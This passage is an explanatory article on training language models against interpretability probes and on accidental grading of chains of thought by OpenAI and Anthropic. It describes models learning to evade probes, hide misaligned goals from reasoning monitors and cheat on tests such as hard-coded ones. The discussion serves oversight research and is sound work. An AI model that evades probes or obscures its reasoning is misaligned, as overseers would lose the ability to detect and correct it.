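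The other way is to treat the score as an ordinary number and subtract it from the reward. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for the task, $\lambda$ the weight of the probe's score, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the model writes $y$. In its basic form, the update for each attempt is:

$$\left(R(y) - \lambda\, q(h_\theta(y))\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Over many attempts, this makes texts with a high total reward more likely. It contains no derivative of $q$, so it doesn't point towards activations that the probe can't read. The forum post argues that if the probe starts out accurate, nearly all the attempts it passes will be honest, and training will mostly reinforce honesty. The earlier sum shows that honest attempts must also succeed often enough to outnumber the few cheats that the probe misses.

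Rewarding a model based on a probe's output can still go wrong in two ways. The model may learn to write text that the probe misclassifies, such as a sincere-sounding excuse for a hard-coded test. Its activations may also drift during training until the probe no longer reads them correctly. Developers can keep this drift from affecting the reward by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as the copy reads the new text. The model being trained can then affect its reward only through the text it writes, though that text can still lead to a wrong probe result.

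Some people expect that using a probe's score as a reward would be worse than passing gradients through the probe. One commenter guessed that the gradients would break only that probe, while the reward would teach the model to evade many probes at once.

### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading networks' internals, used the frozen-copy method to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026, *Features as Rewards*). The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

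A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can check such claims by searching the web, but this is too expensive to do throughout training. The researchers used Gemini to label a set of claims, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a note that keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are used as the reward. The original Gemma also judges whether each note is readable and on topic. Scoring the first 300 steps of training cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini.

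The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It wrote 32 possible notes for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. The reduction came from three places:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less in the first place | 10 |
| Notes inserted into the answer make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| The notes correct or retract individual claims | 13 |

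Only the first row measures the trained model without probes and notes. Much of the improvement in the second row doesn't require the training. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, inserting notes from the untrained model already reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%. Of every 100 hallucinations that the trained model still wrote, the probes caught only 56, and the model correctly fixed or retracted about 32.

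Prasad and colleagues checked whether training had only taught the model to score well on the probes without hallucinating less. Gemini graded the final answers using web search, so better probe scores alone wouldn't have been enough to lower the hallucination rate. The model also didn't lower the rate by simply saying less. Without inserted notes, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time in a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers. Most benchmark scores hardly changed, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

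In the most relevant check, the notes selected with the reward probes were equally good whether the probes used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, so training hadn't made the activations unreadable to the probes. This comparison used a single training run. Gemini's mistakes could also have affected both the probes' training and the final marks, although the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

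The result is good evidence that training on a probe doesn't always break it. But the task gave the model an easy honest option, because it could retract a claim it doubted. An agent with a bug it can't fix has no equally rewarding alternative to cheating. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might lead the model to evade the probes.

### The dispute over training on internals

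Many people in AI safety call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique", and some criticised Goodfire for pursuing it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, so he sees no reason in principle to rule out training on internals. Nobody has yet established the facts that would settle whether training on internals does more harm than good.

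Nanda thinks some goals may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as doing something for the right reasons rather than only because it thought someone was watching. He expects training with a probe to work best where the model has an easy way to succeed other than fooling the probe, because the probe then only has to be harder to fool than the good behaviour is to learn.

His critics' main objection is that a detector used in training can no longer serve as a held-out check. If developers train on behaviour, they can still look for trouble in the reasoning, and then in the activations. If they train on the activations and the signs of trouble disappear, the training may only have hidden the trouble, and developers have nothing further to inspect. One critic also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody proved that it caused obfuscation, which puts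 the burden of proof on the wrong side.

A reader of *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* proposed a simple way to weigh the loss. Suppose a training run produces an aligned model with probability $p_a$, a misaligned model that the detector catches with probability $p_c$, and a misaligned model that it misses with probability $p_u$. The developers keep the detector out of training and start again whenever it catches something. The chance that the model they finally accept is misaligned is:

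$$\frac{p_u}{1 - p_c}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a 70% chance of producing an aligned model, a 25% chance of producing a misaligned model that the detector catches, and a 5% chance of producing a misaligned model that it misses. If the developers use the detector only as a held-out check, discarding each model it catches and training again until one passes, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model is 6.7%. If they instead train on the detector, and this makes half of the catchable models aligned and teaches the other half to evade it, the chance is 17.5%. Training on the detector would have to make over 93% of the catchable models aligned to do better than the held-out check.

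The post's author objected that a real model can behave well in some situations and badly in others, rather than being simply aligned or misaligned, so the question is how training changes the mixture. The calculation also assumes that developers have the resources to start again and that each run is independent of the last. Even so, it shows how much developers lose if they have only one good detector.

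Nanda suggests that researchers may have several tests, since training might break simple probes but leave more complex ones working, or break all probes but leave activation oracles working. He also doubts that current tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using quick tools during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. The company concedes that this is untested and that tools relying on the same assumptions about networks might fail together.

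Retraining the probe is more contentious. Retraining can make an outdated probe work on the changed activations, and one commenter saw no reason to stop updating it. Nanda worries that repeating this cycle would eventually produce a model on which no probe works. He would rather train against a fixed probe and then test whether a new one works.

Developers can also use a detector to repair the training tasks without adding its score to the reward. Another commenter suggested watching a measure of cheating during training and stopping when it rises. The developers would then fix the tasks the model had learned to cheat on and resume from a version saved before the cheating began. Training would never reward the model for evading the detector, though a form of cheating the detector misses could still survive by chance.

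Steven Byrnes accepts the critics' case against the usual way of training on internals, but defends a narrower version based on human compassion. We can feel bad because we believe a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain turns some beliefs into reward. In his account, this reward changes what we want, while our beliefs change separately, according to how well they predict events, so the reward doesn't directly push our beliefs into a form the brain can't read.

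Byrnes later acknowledged a gap in this argument. If a system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make it repeat the plan. People do something similar when they avoid visiting a sick relative because it upsets them. They still know that the relative is ill, but the knowledge affects them less.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* rates Byrnes's arrangement safer than a frozen copy. Its author expects that arrangement to be hard to build with language models, which don't have separate places for beliefs and desires.

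### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. In May 2026 it admitted to breaking this policy by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a new automated search found that some graders had scored the reasoning during the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

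OpenAI investigated the effects of accidentally grading reasoning during training and showed a draft to outside reviewers. They mostly agreed with it in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

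For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the model had mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had always marked it down, only 15 attempts in a million would have been penalized for it. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) But training on this scale involves so many attempts that the model might still have learned to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed this kind of admission. If it had, the model would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning, but developers would have lost evidence about its aims.

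Anthropic has had similar accidents. Its graders saw the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning in its risk assessment, so protecting it wasn't a top priority.

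Redwood thought that checking 100 random examples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 0.9998$$

The chance is only about 1% for an error that affects 0.01% of episodes. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the grader's score changes.

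Preventing these accidents wouldn't remove every pressure on the reasoning. Redwood thinks habits that spread from the answers to the reasoning may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. New models can also inherit obscure reasoning when they learn from the outputs of older ones. One of Nanda's critics said that OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches models to reason from written rules, also shapes the chain of thought, and that OpenAI hasn't shown that this method avoids obfuscation.

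Training on internals seems further from use in the largest models. Nanda said he would be very surprised to see it there soon, because it would complicate training systems that are already expensive and delicate. A commenter disagreed and thought adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days' work.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

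That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, reports that Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals to monitor training runs. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they won't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.
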